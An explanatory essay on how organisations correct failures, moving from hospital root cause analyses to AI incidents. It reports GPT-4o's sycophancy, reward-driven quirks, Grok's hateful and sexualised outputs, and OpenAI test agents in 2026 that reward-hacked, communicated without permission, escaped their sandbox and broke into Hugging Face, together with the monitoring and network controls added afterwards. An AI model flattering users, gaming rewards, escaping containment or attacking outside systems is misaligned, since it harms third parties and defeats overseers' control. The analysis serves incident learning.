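After a serious event, hospitals commonly carry out a *root cause analysis*, in which a small team reviews records, interviews staff and proposes changes. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) examined 302 of these analyses from one large American teaching hospital, covering 2001 to 2008. Only 106 proposed any solution. Training was the most common, making up 20 per cent of solutions, followed closely by changes to a process and then by reinforcing an existing policy. In one case, surgeons had left a sponge inside a patient. The team concluded that the policy for counting sponges was "effective as written", attributed the event partly to human error, and proposed re-emphasising the policy at staff meetings.

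Objects left in patients, medication errors and operations on the wrong part of the body kept happening despite repeated reviews. Kellogg and colleagues blame the quality of the solutions. They may well be right, but repetition alone is weak evidence. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, or 280,000 over eight years. If surgeons left something behind in one operation in 10,000 (an invented rate), there would be 28 cases. If the reviews had prevented half of them, the other 14 would be enough for the same event to happen almost every year.

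Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation in Local Health Care*, extracted 4,579 recommendations from this study and others. Of the 3,262 that fitted the veterans' hierarchy, 6.8 per cent were strong, 28 per cent intermediate and 65 per cent weak. Strong actions made up only 4.9 per cent of all 4,579. Another 656 recommendations were too vague to classify, including 280 whose full text was "provide counseling".

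Results vary widely from place to place. Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020) read 214 reports from Hong Kong's public hospitals for *Our first review*, one of the studies Lea and colleagues included. They rated 2 per cent of the recommendations as strong and 82 per cent as weak. Bowditch and colleagues sampled 300 investigations of the most serious incidents in three Australian states in 2022 and 2023, and rated 6 per cent of actions as strong but only 43 per cent as weak. Training made up 61 per cent of the Hong Kong recommendations and 16 per cent of the Australian actions. The Australian investigations more often proposed reviewing an existing policy, which both groups of researchers rated as intermediate. Reviewing a policy probably doesn't protect patients much better than training does, so the Australian record may look better than it is.

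These percentages also depend on whether researchers count actions or investigations. Only 6 per cent of the Australian actions were strong, but 20 per cent of the investigations included at least one strong action. The second figure is probably more useful. If a team recommends one interlock and nine training sessions, only 10 per cent of its actions are strong, but the training hardly matters if the interlock works.

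### Better investigations, similar remedies

Investigators may recommend weak actions because they misunderstand the accident. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, who studied investigations in several industries, summed up part of this problem in the title of their 2009 paper on eight investigation manuals, *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*. A manual that assumes accidents begin with human error will lead investigators to find human error. The title of their 2010 paper, *What you find is not always what you fix*, adds that even a correct finding may not lead to a matching remedy. According to Lea and colleagues' summary of this work, recommendations also depend on costs and benefits, whether other people will cooperate, and what the investigator happens to know.

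The Hong Kong reports contain both problems. Thirty per cent of the root causes the teams named were failures by staff to follow a policy. The teams often called this a "violation", even where someone had forgotten a step, and then recommended retraining. But about a third of the causes they named were conditions such as communication, equipment and the working environment. If the teams had matched their recommendations to the causes they found, far more than 2 per cent of the recommendations should have been strong.

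England's National Health Service has since tried to improve what investigators look for by replacing root cause analysis with a systems-based approach, which examines how people, tasks, equipment and the organisation affect one another. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared seven older reports with seven newer ones from one mental health organisation. The average quality score rose from 1.09 to 1.73 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the scale's designers had the newer kind of report in mind. The remedies changed much less, with administrative controls making up 82 per cent of the recommendations in the older reports and 89 per cent in the newer ones.

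That difference could be due to chance, and the two sets of reports covered different kinds of incident. The newer reports contained more recommendations above the administrative level, 15 compared with 10, but these made up a smaller share only because the total number of recommendations more than doubled. The new approach may have helped a little, but it did not shift investigators away from recommending rules and training.

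Making investigators independent does not seem to solve the problem either. In *From safety science to operational reality*, Peerally, Sutton and colleagues (2026) studied the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, a national body that England modelled partly on its air accident investigators. They rated 36 of the 39 recommendations in its 2021 and 2022 reports as weak, three as intermediate and none as strong. These ratings may be too harsh, because a national policy can lead hospitals to make stronger changes locally. But the branch mostly addressed other national bodies, which can issue guidance but don't build the equipment, whereas air accident investigators can address a manufacturer.

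### Why the weaker action wins

A series of medication errors in Hong Kong shows why it matters who can change the design. Staff had given patients drugs to which they had a known allergy. The allergies were in the electronic record, but they had been typed as free text, which the software could not check against a prescription. Some review teams recommended that staff check allergy histories more carefully, while others recommended converting the free text into structured entries so that the software could raise an alert.

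The software change is the better fix because it removes the reason the check failed. But all of Hong Kong's public hospitals share a record system, and Kwok and colleagues explain that a team that wants to change it must convince committees at several levels and then wait for feasibility tests, which usually takes months if not years. A department can instead hold a training session next week without asking anyone. Hospitals that used the Therac-25 similarly depended on its manufacturer for any redesign.

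Concerns about money and reputation also weaken recommendations. For *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* (2025), Bierbaum, Yu and colleagues interviewed 110 people involved in hospital reviews, most of them in Australia. The interviewees described a "learned powerlessness", in which a team identifies a solution but doesn't recommend it because it expects executives to reject the cost. Executives also weakened draft recommendations because they worried about politicians, the press or their organisation's reputation. England's national investigators told Peerally and colleagues that they had also softened recommendations after the recipients called them unachievable.

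The recipients also complained that investigators often failed to show how large the problem was or what the solution would cost. This was a fair complaint, because money a hospital spends on one hazard can't be spent on another. Recipients were also concerned about liability, and one described each new recommendation as "another thing you're liable for". This concern probably favours retraining over redesign, since agreeing to redesign a machine can look like an admission that the old design was dangerous.

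Investigators also work under deadlines, which interviewees put at 60 days in New South Wales and 90 in Queensland. They spend much of this time finding out what happened and can end up rushing the recommendations. One interviewee suggested keeping 60 days for the findings and adding a month for the recommendations. That seems sensible, provided the hospital deals with any immediate danger first. Deadlines are useful because patients remain exposed until somebody acts, and some interviewees said they helped to hold people to account.

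Investigators may reasonably recommend a weaker action because it is more likely to be approved. In a made-up example, a software change would prevent 90 per cent of repeat accidents but has only a 20 per cent chance of approval, while training would prevent 25 per cent and has a 95 per cent chance. On average, recommending the software change would prevent 18 per cent of repeats (0.9 × 0.2) and recommending training would prevent about 24 per cent (0.25 × 0.95), so an investigator who could recommend only one should choose training.

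An investigator can usually recommend both weak and strong actions. The Joint Commission's *Development of Strong Corrective Actions* (2016), guidance from the main accreditor of American hospitals, calls for at least one strong or intermediate action for every root cause, and accepts weaker ones as temporary measures until the stronger ones are ready. The danger is that executives never fix the software once a temporary measure is in place.

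### How far to trust the ranking

The counts show that investigators seldom recommend the actions safety specialists rank highest, but they do not show how many more patients came to harm as a result. Lea and colleagues point out that hospitals use such rankings with "minimal empirical evidence", and that none of the studies they reviewed comprehensively reported how often incidents recurred. In one of those studies, managers in American veterans' hospitals rated the results of 84 per cent of 277 completed actions as "better" or "much better", but they were judging changes in their own hospitals.

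Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, doubt that the ranking is valid for hospitals. They classified 42 changes planned by four British clinical teams, which had looked for hazards before anything went wrong. Under the NIOSH ranking, 35 were weak. These included training, a trolley stocked with everything needed to treat sepsis, and more hours for a pharmacist on the ward. Such different changes seem unlikely to be equally weak. Liberati and colleagues object that the ranking ignores how well people design and carry out an action, whether it fits the hazard, and whether staff and managers will support it.

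Accidents with automation give these objections some support. The Dutch pilots who practised varied failures did far better than those who practised predictable ones, although a hierarchy would class both as training. The modified microswitches on the Therac-25 would rank above Airbus's procedure for the A330 because the switches changed the machine, even though AECL had only guessed at the cause of the overdose. The ranking is most useful for comparing actions aimed at the same, correctly identified hazard. If the diagnosis is wrong, a strong action may cost more than a weak one and still leave the hazard in place.

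Strong actions can also create new hazards. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that safety devices make a complex system more complex, and so add unforeseen ways for it to fail. MCAS, which Boeing added to improve the 737 MAX's handling, is an example.

A backup can also provide less protection than expected. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025) describes a radiotherapy clinic where a second physicist checks every treatment plan. If the clinic is too busy, both physicists may miss the same item. And when a backup does catch an error, staff may not notice that the original safeguard failed, so that safeguard can keep getting worse. These problems don't make reminders preferable to redesign, but they do mean that an engineered fix needs as much testing as the machine it is supposed to make safer.

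### Why famous failures mislead

Organisations use procedural fixes so often that most recurrences would follow one even if these fixes worked as well as any other kind. Counting the accidents that follow them therefore doesn't show how well they work. Suppose that 1,000 accidents lead to 60 strong fixes and 940 weaker ones, which is roughly the proportion in hospitals, and that one fix in ten fails, whatever its strength. There will then be six recurrences after strong fixes and 94 after weaker ones. Somebody who reads all 100 accident reports may conclude that weaker fixes are useless, even though they failed no more often than the strong ones.

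A fair comparison of different kinds of fixes requires knowing how many of each were made and how many failed. Few people collect these numbers, because an accident that doesn't happen again produces no report. The 737 MAX crashes and the Therac-25 overdoses can show how a fix fails, but not how often fixes fail.

The timing of a fix can also make it look better than it is. Organisations tend to act after an unusually bad spell, and the next spell will usually be better anyway. Suppose the chemical plant overheats once in five years on average, but overheats twice in one year, and management responds with a checklist. Even if every technician ignores the checklist, the chance of no overheating in the following year is about 82 per cent. A manager who compares the two years will probably think the checklist worked.

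### Thirty years without an accident

The obvious way to test a fix is to wait and see whether the accident happens again, but this takes surprisingly long for rare accidents.

If accidents occur independently at a steady average rate of *r* per year, the chance of having none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*). This chance is 5 per cent when *r* is about 3/*T*. After *T* years without an accident, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/*T*, which is the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the clean record.

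At the chemical plant, the old rate was one overheating in five years, or 0.2 a year. After five clean years, the upper bound is 3/5, or 0.6 a year. That is three times the old rate, so the record is too short to rule out that the fix made things worse. Showing any improvement takes 15 clean years, when the bound falls to 0.2. Showing that the rate has at least halved takes 30, when the bound falls to 0.1. A single accident during that time would extend the wait to about 47 years.

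By then the plant would have replaced the controller, the technicians and probably the tank, so the result would apply to a system that no longer existed. An organisation that closes a case after two years without another accident has learned almost nothing from those years about whether its fix worked.

Pooling experience from similar machines helps if enough of them are in use. Thirty plants with the same controller, fix and original accident rate would accumulate 30 years of experience in one year. A large fleet of driverless cars accumulates experience of common events very quickly, although each new software release changes the system being tested. However, only time in which the accident could have happened counts, which excludes the quiet period after the Air Force restricted Patriot launches.

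### Faster evidence

Near misses are one substitute for accidents in judging a fix, because they happen much more often. *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*, guidance on hospital investigations from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, gives a range of 10 to 300 near misses for every harmful event. If the plant has 10 near misses for every overheating, the 30-year wait shrinks to three years without a near miss. With 300, it shrinks to about five weeks.

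Counting near misses shows whether a fix worked only if near misses and accidents decrease together, and a fix can easily change that relationship. The Therac-20's interlocks were protecting patients, but a count of blown fuses would have made them look useless. The count can also fall because people stop reporting. Hospital reporting systems detect only a minority of incidents, as Lea and colleagues note, and a manager who reacts angrily to reports will soon receive fewer.

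Counting something the machine records by itself is safer. The plant's controller could log every change to manual mode and how long the technician took to respond. If the average delay fell from ten minutes to one, management would have good evidence within months that technicians were noticing the mode change, whether or not anyone filed a report. If there is a backup, the log should also include each time it had to act, so that the backup can't hide a failing safeguard.

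Surprise exercises are quicker still, because trainers introduce the fault without warning instead of waiting for it to occur. They then see whether the operator or the modified machine handles the fault correctly. The Army's 2006 user test of Patriot exposed continuing errors in this way without endangering a real aircraft. AI developers can similarly replay a recorded incident to a changed model.

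Exposing a bad fix takes far fewer test crews than confirming a good one. If *n* crews all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. The FAA would have needed about 300 crews to pass a surprise test, with no failures, to support its assumption that only 1 per cent would fail to carry out the 737 MAX directive. But if 30 per cent of crews would really have failed, a test of ten crews would have produced at least two failures 85 per cent of the time. If the 1 per cent assumption had been right, that would happen in only about one in 230 such tests. A few days in a simulator could have given the FAA strong reason to doubt its assumption before the second crash.

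An exercise has limits too. Operators who suspect a test may be more alert than usual. The result also shows how often the fix works when somebody needs it, but not how often somebody will need it.

The easiest check is whether the change is still in use. The Joint Commission distinguishes a *process measure*, which confirms that an organisation has made a change, from an *outcome measure*, which determines whether the change was effective. It requires at least one for each action, so a hospital could meet the requirement with the attendance list from a training session. A process measure can't prove that a fix works, but if it shows that nobody follows the new procedure, the hospital can tell that the fix isn't working without waiting 30 years.

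Organisations often fail to check even whether recommendations were carried out. Bierbaum and colleagues interviewed someone from Queensland who had a live dashboard where managers signed off recommendations as complete. An internal audit found no effective process for verifying these sign-offs, and the interviewee doubted that most of the older recommendations had been properly carried out.

The check should come long enough after the accident that people have turned their attention elsewhere, and the inspector should watch the work or test the equipment instead of reading the manual. Engineered fixes need checking too, because people disconnect devices that get in their way. At the chemical plant, an inspector could heat the emergency device's sensor past 70 degrees once a year and see whether the cooling valve opens. The test would take perhaps an hour and would reveal whether somebody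 had switched the device off after it spoiled too many batches.

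## How AI companies corrected faulty chatbots

A chatbot is harder to check than the emergency device at the chemical plant, because users can type anything and the developers did not write its answers. Its operators are the staff who change, release and monitor the model. They can test some messages, but they cannot fully predict how the model will answer the millions of others.

The difficulty comes from how developers make these models. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called *weights*, which a computer adjusts during training. After the model learns from a large body of text, developers put it through *post-training*. They give it examples of good answers, then have it write its own and score these automatically. The scores are called *reward signals*, and the computer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers choose the examples and how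 answers are scored, but they have to test the model to find out how it behaves.

### What staff can change

When a released model misbehaves, staff can retrain it, but the quickest option is usually to edit the *system prompt*, a set of written instructions that the company places before every conversation.

| Fix | What staff change | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | The written instructions | The weights, and so whatever the model learned in training |
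| Rollback | Which version of the model users get | The training methods and release process that produced the bad version |
| Retraining | The weights | The release process, which must catch any new fault that retraining introduces |
| Filter | Which requests or answers get through | The model, and any app or website without the filter |
| Release rule | What staff must test or approve before a launch | Models already in use, and faults that no test looks for |

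A prompt edit is technically an engineered fix because it changes software, but it works much like a procedural fix because it adds an instruction without changing the model that has to follow it. Its advantage over a line in a plant's manual is that the model processes the prompt in every conversation, so nobody can forget to read it. But the effect of a new line depends on the model's training and the other lines in the prompt. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites two computer scientists who described prompt editing as the way to change a chatbot's output very quickly with no regard for the rest of the system. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that prompts are easy to modify but have "a more limited impact" than changes in post-training.

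### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it told users what they seemed to want to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

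A modest change in how much users' ratings count can reverse what training encourages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings count for a fifth of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. The two answers tie when users' ratings count for a third.

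OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. The model did well on fixed sets of test messages, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none specifically flagged sycophancy. OpenAI decided not to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone, because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

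None of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy, although its written rules already discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, had an entire section on sycophancy. OpenAI also had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Similarly, engineers at the Washington Metro had devised a better track test, but it had not reached the crews who needed it.

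By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. Staff edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began returning users to the previous version, which took about a day. This order was sensible because the prompt edit could be made immediately, and the rollback removed the whole update, so it would work whichever of the combined changes had caused the problem.

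### New release rules, and later models

A rollback does not prevent the next update from going wrong in the same way, so OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and user trials looked good. It said it would sometimes let volunteers try models early, and would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

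These are procedural fixes for OpenAI's staff, and they fit the diagnosis well because they address both the missing test and the decision to overrule the testers. The test is probably the more dependable fix. Testers may well feel that a good update is slightly off too, so managers still have to judge which doubts are serious, often under pressure to launch.

OpenAI also changed its training for GPT-5, released in August 2025, by scoring answers for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower scores are better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons at length 0.040. In early trials on real traffic, GPT-5 was sycophantic 69 per cent less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75 per cent less often with paying users. OpenAI had already corrected the GPT-4o used for comparison, so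 the improvement did not come simply from undoing the April update.

However, OpenAI designed both the training and the measurement, and a model trained to score well may learn to avoid only the kinds of sycophancy that the scoring detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a critical review of the release, accepts that making blatant flattery subtler was a large improvement, but argues that targeting the specific bad behaviour will not work in the long run because people may stop noticing the flattery. The drop in sycophancy in real traffic is some evidence against this worry, but only if OpenAI's measure can detect subtle flattery.

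OpenAI's release process seems to have changed. After some users complained that GPT-5 was too formal, OpenAI made it warmer. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's announcement that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In April, the company had no such test to run before a launch. The user who started the thread was already complaining about unwanted praise such as "Great question!", which may mean that the test missed something or that this user disliked the new style. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added a test set for emotional reliance.

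Sycophancy in general has been harder to remove than the April update. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes a Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026. The researchers gave 11 models from several companies about 2,000 stories from an online forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. In an experiment with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that model more and were keener to use it again. This preference helps explain why the fault keeps coming back, since a company that trains on what users like will tend to produce flattery unless something else in the training counteracts it.

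The trend since then is unclear. Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* summarises another Stanford study, which found that almost half of the known weaknesses of language models had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but that sycophancy had grown. In November 2026, TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* reported on research in which chatbots that rejected an obvious falsehood would accept it after a user insisted several times. The researchers' university added that companies had made substantial changes since the study. Some users still complain that ChatGPT flatters everyone, but a reporter's five tests in TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* did not support that complaint. On this evidence, OpenAI's fix seems to have prevented another episode like April's so far without removing the tendency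 behind it.

### A habit that survived its first fix

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a much less serious fault in more detail, and shows how a cause can outlast the feature that produced it. It explains why OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent. Staff investigated but were not very concerned.

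The habit grew stronger in GPT-5.4, and this time staff noticed that it was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That setting produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. A reward signal meant to encourage the nerdy style had given higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI had applied the reward only to that personality, but the habit spread to answers without it. Developers then used some of the model's own answers as training examples, which reinforced the habit.

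In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the personality, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. Staff would probably have thought the problem solved if they had stopped there, but GPT-5.5, which never had the personality, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before anyone found the cause, and the training examples contained many of the creatures. OpenAI removed the faulty reward and began filtering the examples too late for GPT-5.5. Staff therefore added a line to the prompt in OpenAI's coding tool telling the model not to mention goblins unless they were relevant. The line appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

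The prompt edit was a reasonable stopgap in this case because staff knew the cause and had already changed the training for later models. OpenAI gave no figures for a model trained entirely after the training fix, so its account does not show whether the fix worked. The case also illustrates that a training fix can take a whole model generation to reach users. If the behavior had been dangerous, the company would have had to choose between relying on a prompt and delaying GPT-5.5.

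### Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers questions publicly on Musk's social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up the far-right conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. xAI had given a similar explanation in February, after someone changed the prompt to stop Grok from naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation.

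xAI restored the old prompt and promised to publish its system prompts, prevent staff from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that whoever made the change had got around an existing review, so a stricter rule would help only if staff could not bypass it as well. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders spot a strange instruction, but it cannot reveal changes made elsewhere. The Decoder points out that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump had remained softer in April tests even though, according to xAI, the prompt had not changed.

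Less than two months later, Grok produced antisemitic posts, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought a set of discarded instructions back into use. xAI's staff ran experiments and identified three lines as responsible. These lines instructed Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In threads with extremist posts, these instructions steered Grok towards more extremism.

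According to xAI, nobody had edited the prompt this time, so the review it had promised in May may never have applied. Similarly, the plant's rule about checking the letter did not apply when the controller changed mode by itself. xAI had also promised monitoring. Staff noticed the bad answers on the morning of 8 July, but the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

xAI's investigation was better than a guess, because the experiments tied the behaviour to particular lines. It removed the discarded code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. But the experiments identified what had triggered the behaviour, and left open why a few vague instructions about tone were enough to make the model praise Hitler. A model trained to refuse hateful requests more firmly might have received the same lines and merely sounded rude.

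A week later xAI reported two more problems in its new model, Grok 4, according to Willison (2025). When users asked for its surname, Grok searched the web, found jokes about the July incident and answered "MechaHitler". When they asked what it thought about a subject, it searched for the opinions of xAI or Musk. The surname problem could not have existed before the July incident, because the wrong answer came from coverage of that incident. xAI "tweaked the prompts" to deal with both problems.

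OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) reports that X was again investigating Grok in March 2026 over racist and hateful posts. Grok had produced these in response to users' prompts, whereas some of its antisemitic posts in July 2025 had appeared without such prompting. The harm was similar, but no cause has been published, so nobody outside the company can say whether the July fix had failed.

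### Sexualised images

In December 2025, Grok's tools for making and editing images became available to all users. People used them to digitally undress real women and children in photographs, and large numbers of these images soon appeared on X. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. xAI called the problem an "isolated" lapse and said it was urgently fixing its safeguards, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026).

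The company first limited image tools to paying subscribers, which meant fewer people could misuse them, but subscribers still could. On 14 January 2026, X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* adds that the company would block such images in places where they were illegal.

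Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with clothed photographs of themselves and each other, often warning it that the person pictured had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts between 14 and 16 January, and for 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The share fell from 82 to 67 per cent, but with so few prompts, the drop could be chance. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every identical or nearly identical request, so other companies had evidently found ways to prevent this.

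The fix ended the flood of images from Grok's public account on X, but the separate chatbot went on making them. xAI had restricted the image tools where the public had seen the failure and left another route to them open. The repairs to the Therac-25 were narrow in the same way, although xAI had a much easier task than AECL because it could have found the gap by typing the same request into each of its products.

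In June the magazine Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some of these images may have been made before the January restrictions, so they are stronger evidence that old images were poorly removed than that new ones were still being made. But guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating openly.

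The company and its critics disagree about the cause. xAI, now renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, focuses on abusers and says it adjusts its protections as they change tactics. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, which *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as its first such case. Virginia and Oregon sued the company in November. Virginia claims that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature" that the company used to attract users, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (AsiaOne, 2026). As evidence, the state cites Grok's published instructions, which told it to "assume good intent", and the company's marketing of a "spicy mode". No court has yet ruled on these claims.

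### One cause or several?

xAI's own explanations describe separate failures. An employee broke a rule in May, a code update revived old text in July, and the image tools had gaps in their safeguards. A repair to one would have done little about the others. Grok also has a vast number of users, some of whom try hard to make it misbehave, so a series of incidents is partly what anyone should expect. And "a careless company" is too vague to count as a common cause.

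A more specific possible cause is that xAI releases changes to Grok without adequately testing them for serious harm. The experiments that identified the three lines in July could have been run before the update, and a few dozen prompts were enough to reveal the problem with the image tools. Vergnolle adds that none of X's three annual risk reports under European law assessed Grok, and that its safety team reportedly had only two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small would struggle to test a product with tens of millions of users, even if the rules required it.

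This explanation fits the July incident best, because a compulsory test that included threads with hateful posts would probably have stopped that update. It fits the May incident less well, because the person who changed the prompt evaded the existing review and might have evaded a test too, unless the software blocked untested prompts. The explanation may not fit the images at all. If Virginia is right, xAI already knew its tools were permissive and wanted them to be, so a test would only have confirmed that they worked as intended.

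The remaining possible link between the July incident and the images is xAI's choice of objectives. Someone at xAI wrote the line about not being afraid to offend, and someone chose to market a spicy mode. Both choices made Grok less restrained than its competitors. Vergnolle argues that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. In Argyris's terms, xAI's published fixes were single-loop, since they corrected particular lines and gaps without reconsidering how permissive Grok should be. The May incident still looks mostly separate, but it is similar enough to the February one to count as a recurrence of the same problem, weak control over who can change the prompt.

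OpenAI had also let a commercial measure, users' approval, outweigh a warning before a launch. But it publicly identified that decision as a mistake, then changed both its tests and its training. xAI could show a comparable change by running the Reuters prompts and a set of hateful threads through every version of Grok before release and publishing how many each version failed.

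## How AI companies diagnosed the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. The models were running as *agents*, which carry out long tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser. All the break-ins happened during testing, and none involved a product that customers were using.

The tests measured how well the models could attack computer systems, so that the companies could decide what safeguards a release would need. Testers normally switch off the filters that block such attacks in products, because testing with them on would show little of what the model can do. They rely instead on a *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to keep the model away from real systems. In a typical test, called *capture the flag*, the model must break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text.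 Since the testers wanted the models to attack something, an attack on the wrong target could be hard to recognise.

### OpenAI's missed warnings

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In its technical post-mortem of 26 August, OpenAI traces the trouble back to May, when agents that could not get the files they needed during training runs began leaving notes for one another in an internal service meant for installing software. By 26 May, some had also gained internet access that OpenAI had not intended. An internal team noticed the notes and the access at about that time. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

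The agents used the service so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had found and rebuilt the service. Tests resumed on 7 July. Early on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again by another route. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

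Like the repairs to the Therac-25, the July repair fixed the fault that people had found but left another way for the same harm to occur. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team at the company had seen it in May. Rebuilding the service happened to wipe the board, but the agents made a new one.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some of them should have led to an earlier response. The decision on 27 June is easier to excuse than the decision to resume testing, because staff on call may have thought that odd network traffic was normal for a test of hacking skills. By 5 July, however, responders knew that agents had taken over a service they were only supposed to use,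 which was a good reason to wait longer than two days before resuming.

### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns in the agents' behaviour: they tried to cheat by finding solutions online, kept working on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another's messages. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded this kind of cheating, called *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score in a way the developers did not intend.

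The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to join the discussion. Removing the unsolvable tasks, or rewarding agents for giving up safely, would reduce the pressure on agents to break in, which better network security would not do.

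Much of the cheating did nothing to raise the agents' scores. Most of the agents already had the correct answer, but they had read about the test online and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check.

OpenAI also had not applied its product safeguards to these tests. In later experiments, giving agents ChatGPT's instructions and software set-up could make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI already knew what kinds of behaviour to look for when it improved its monitors for the investigation.

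### Reversing the default

After 20 July, OpenAI first blocked the test completely, removed the compromised service from the research environment and cut off outbound network access. By 25 July it had also stopped training and running the model mainly responsible. Like Waymo's freeway halt, these broad measures could work before anyone fully understood the cause.

OpenAI's longer-term changes cover security, monitoring, training and incident response. The company no longer allows direct or indirect internet access in high-risk tests, and enforces this with two separate layers of network controls. It now requires monitoring of the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes while it works, in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It is also expanding training that rewards agents for recognising that a task is broken and then asking for help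 or stopping.

One procedural change addresses the decision on 27 June to let the test continue because nobody saw a need to stop it. Staff who receive a severe alert must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule still relies on people taking alerts seriously, which will be hard if most alerts are false, as it was for the Therac-25's operators. OpenAI is working on software that would stop a test automatically if nobody responds.

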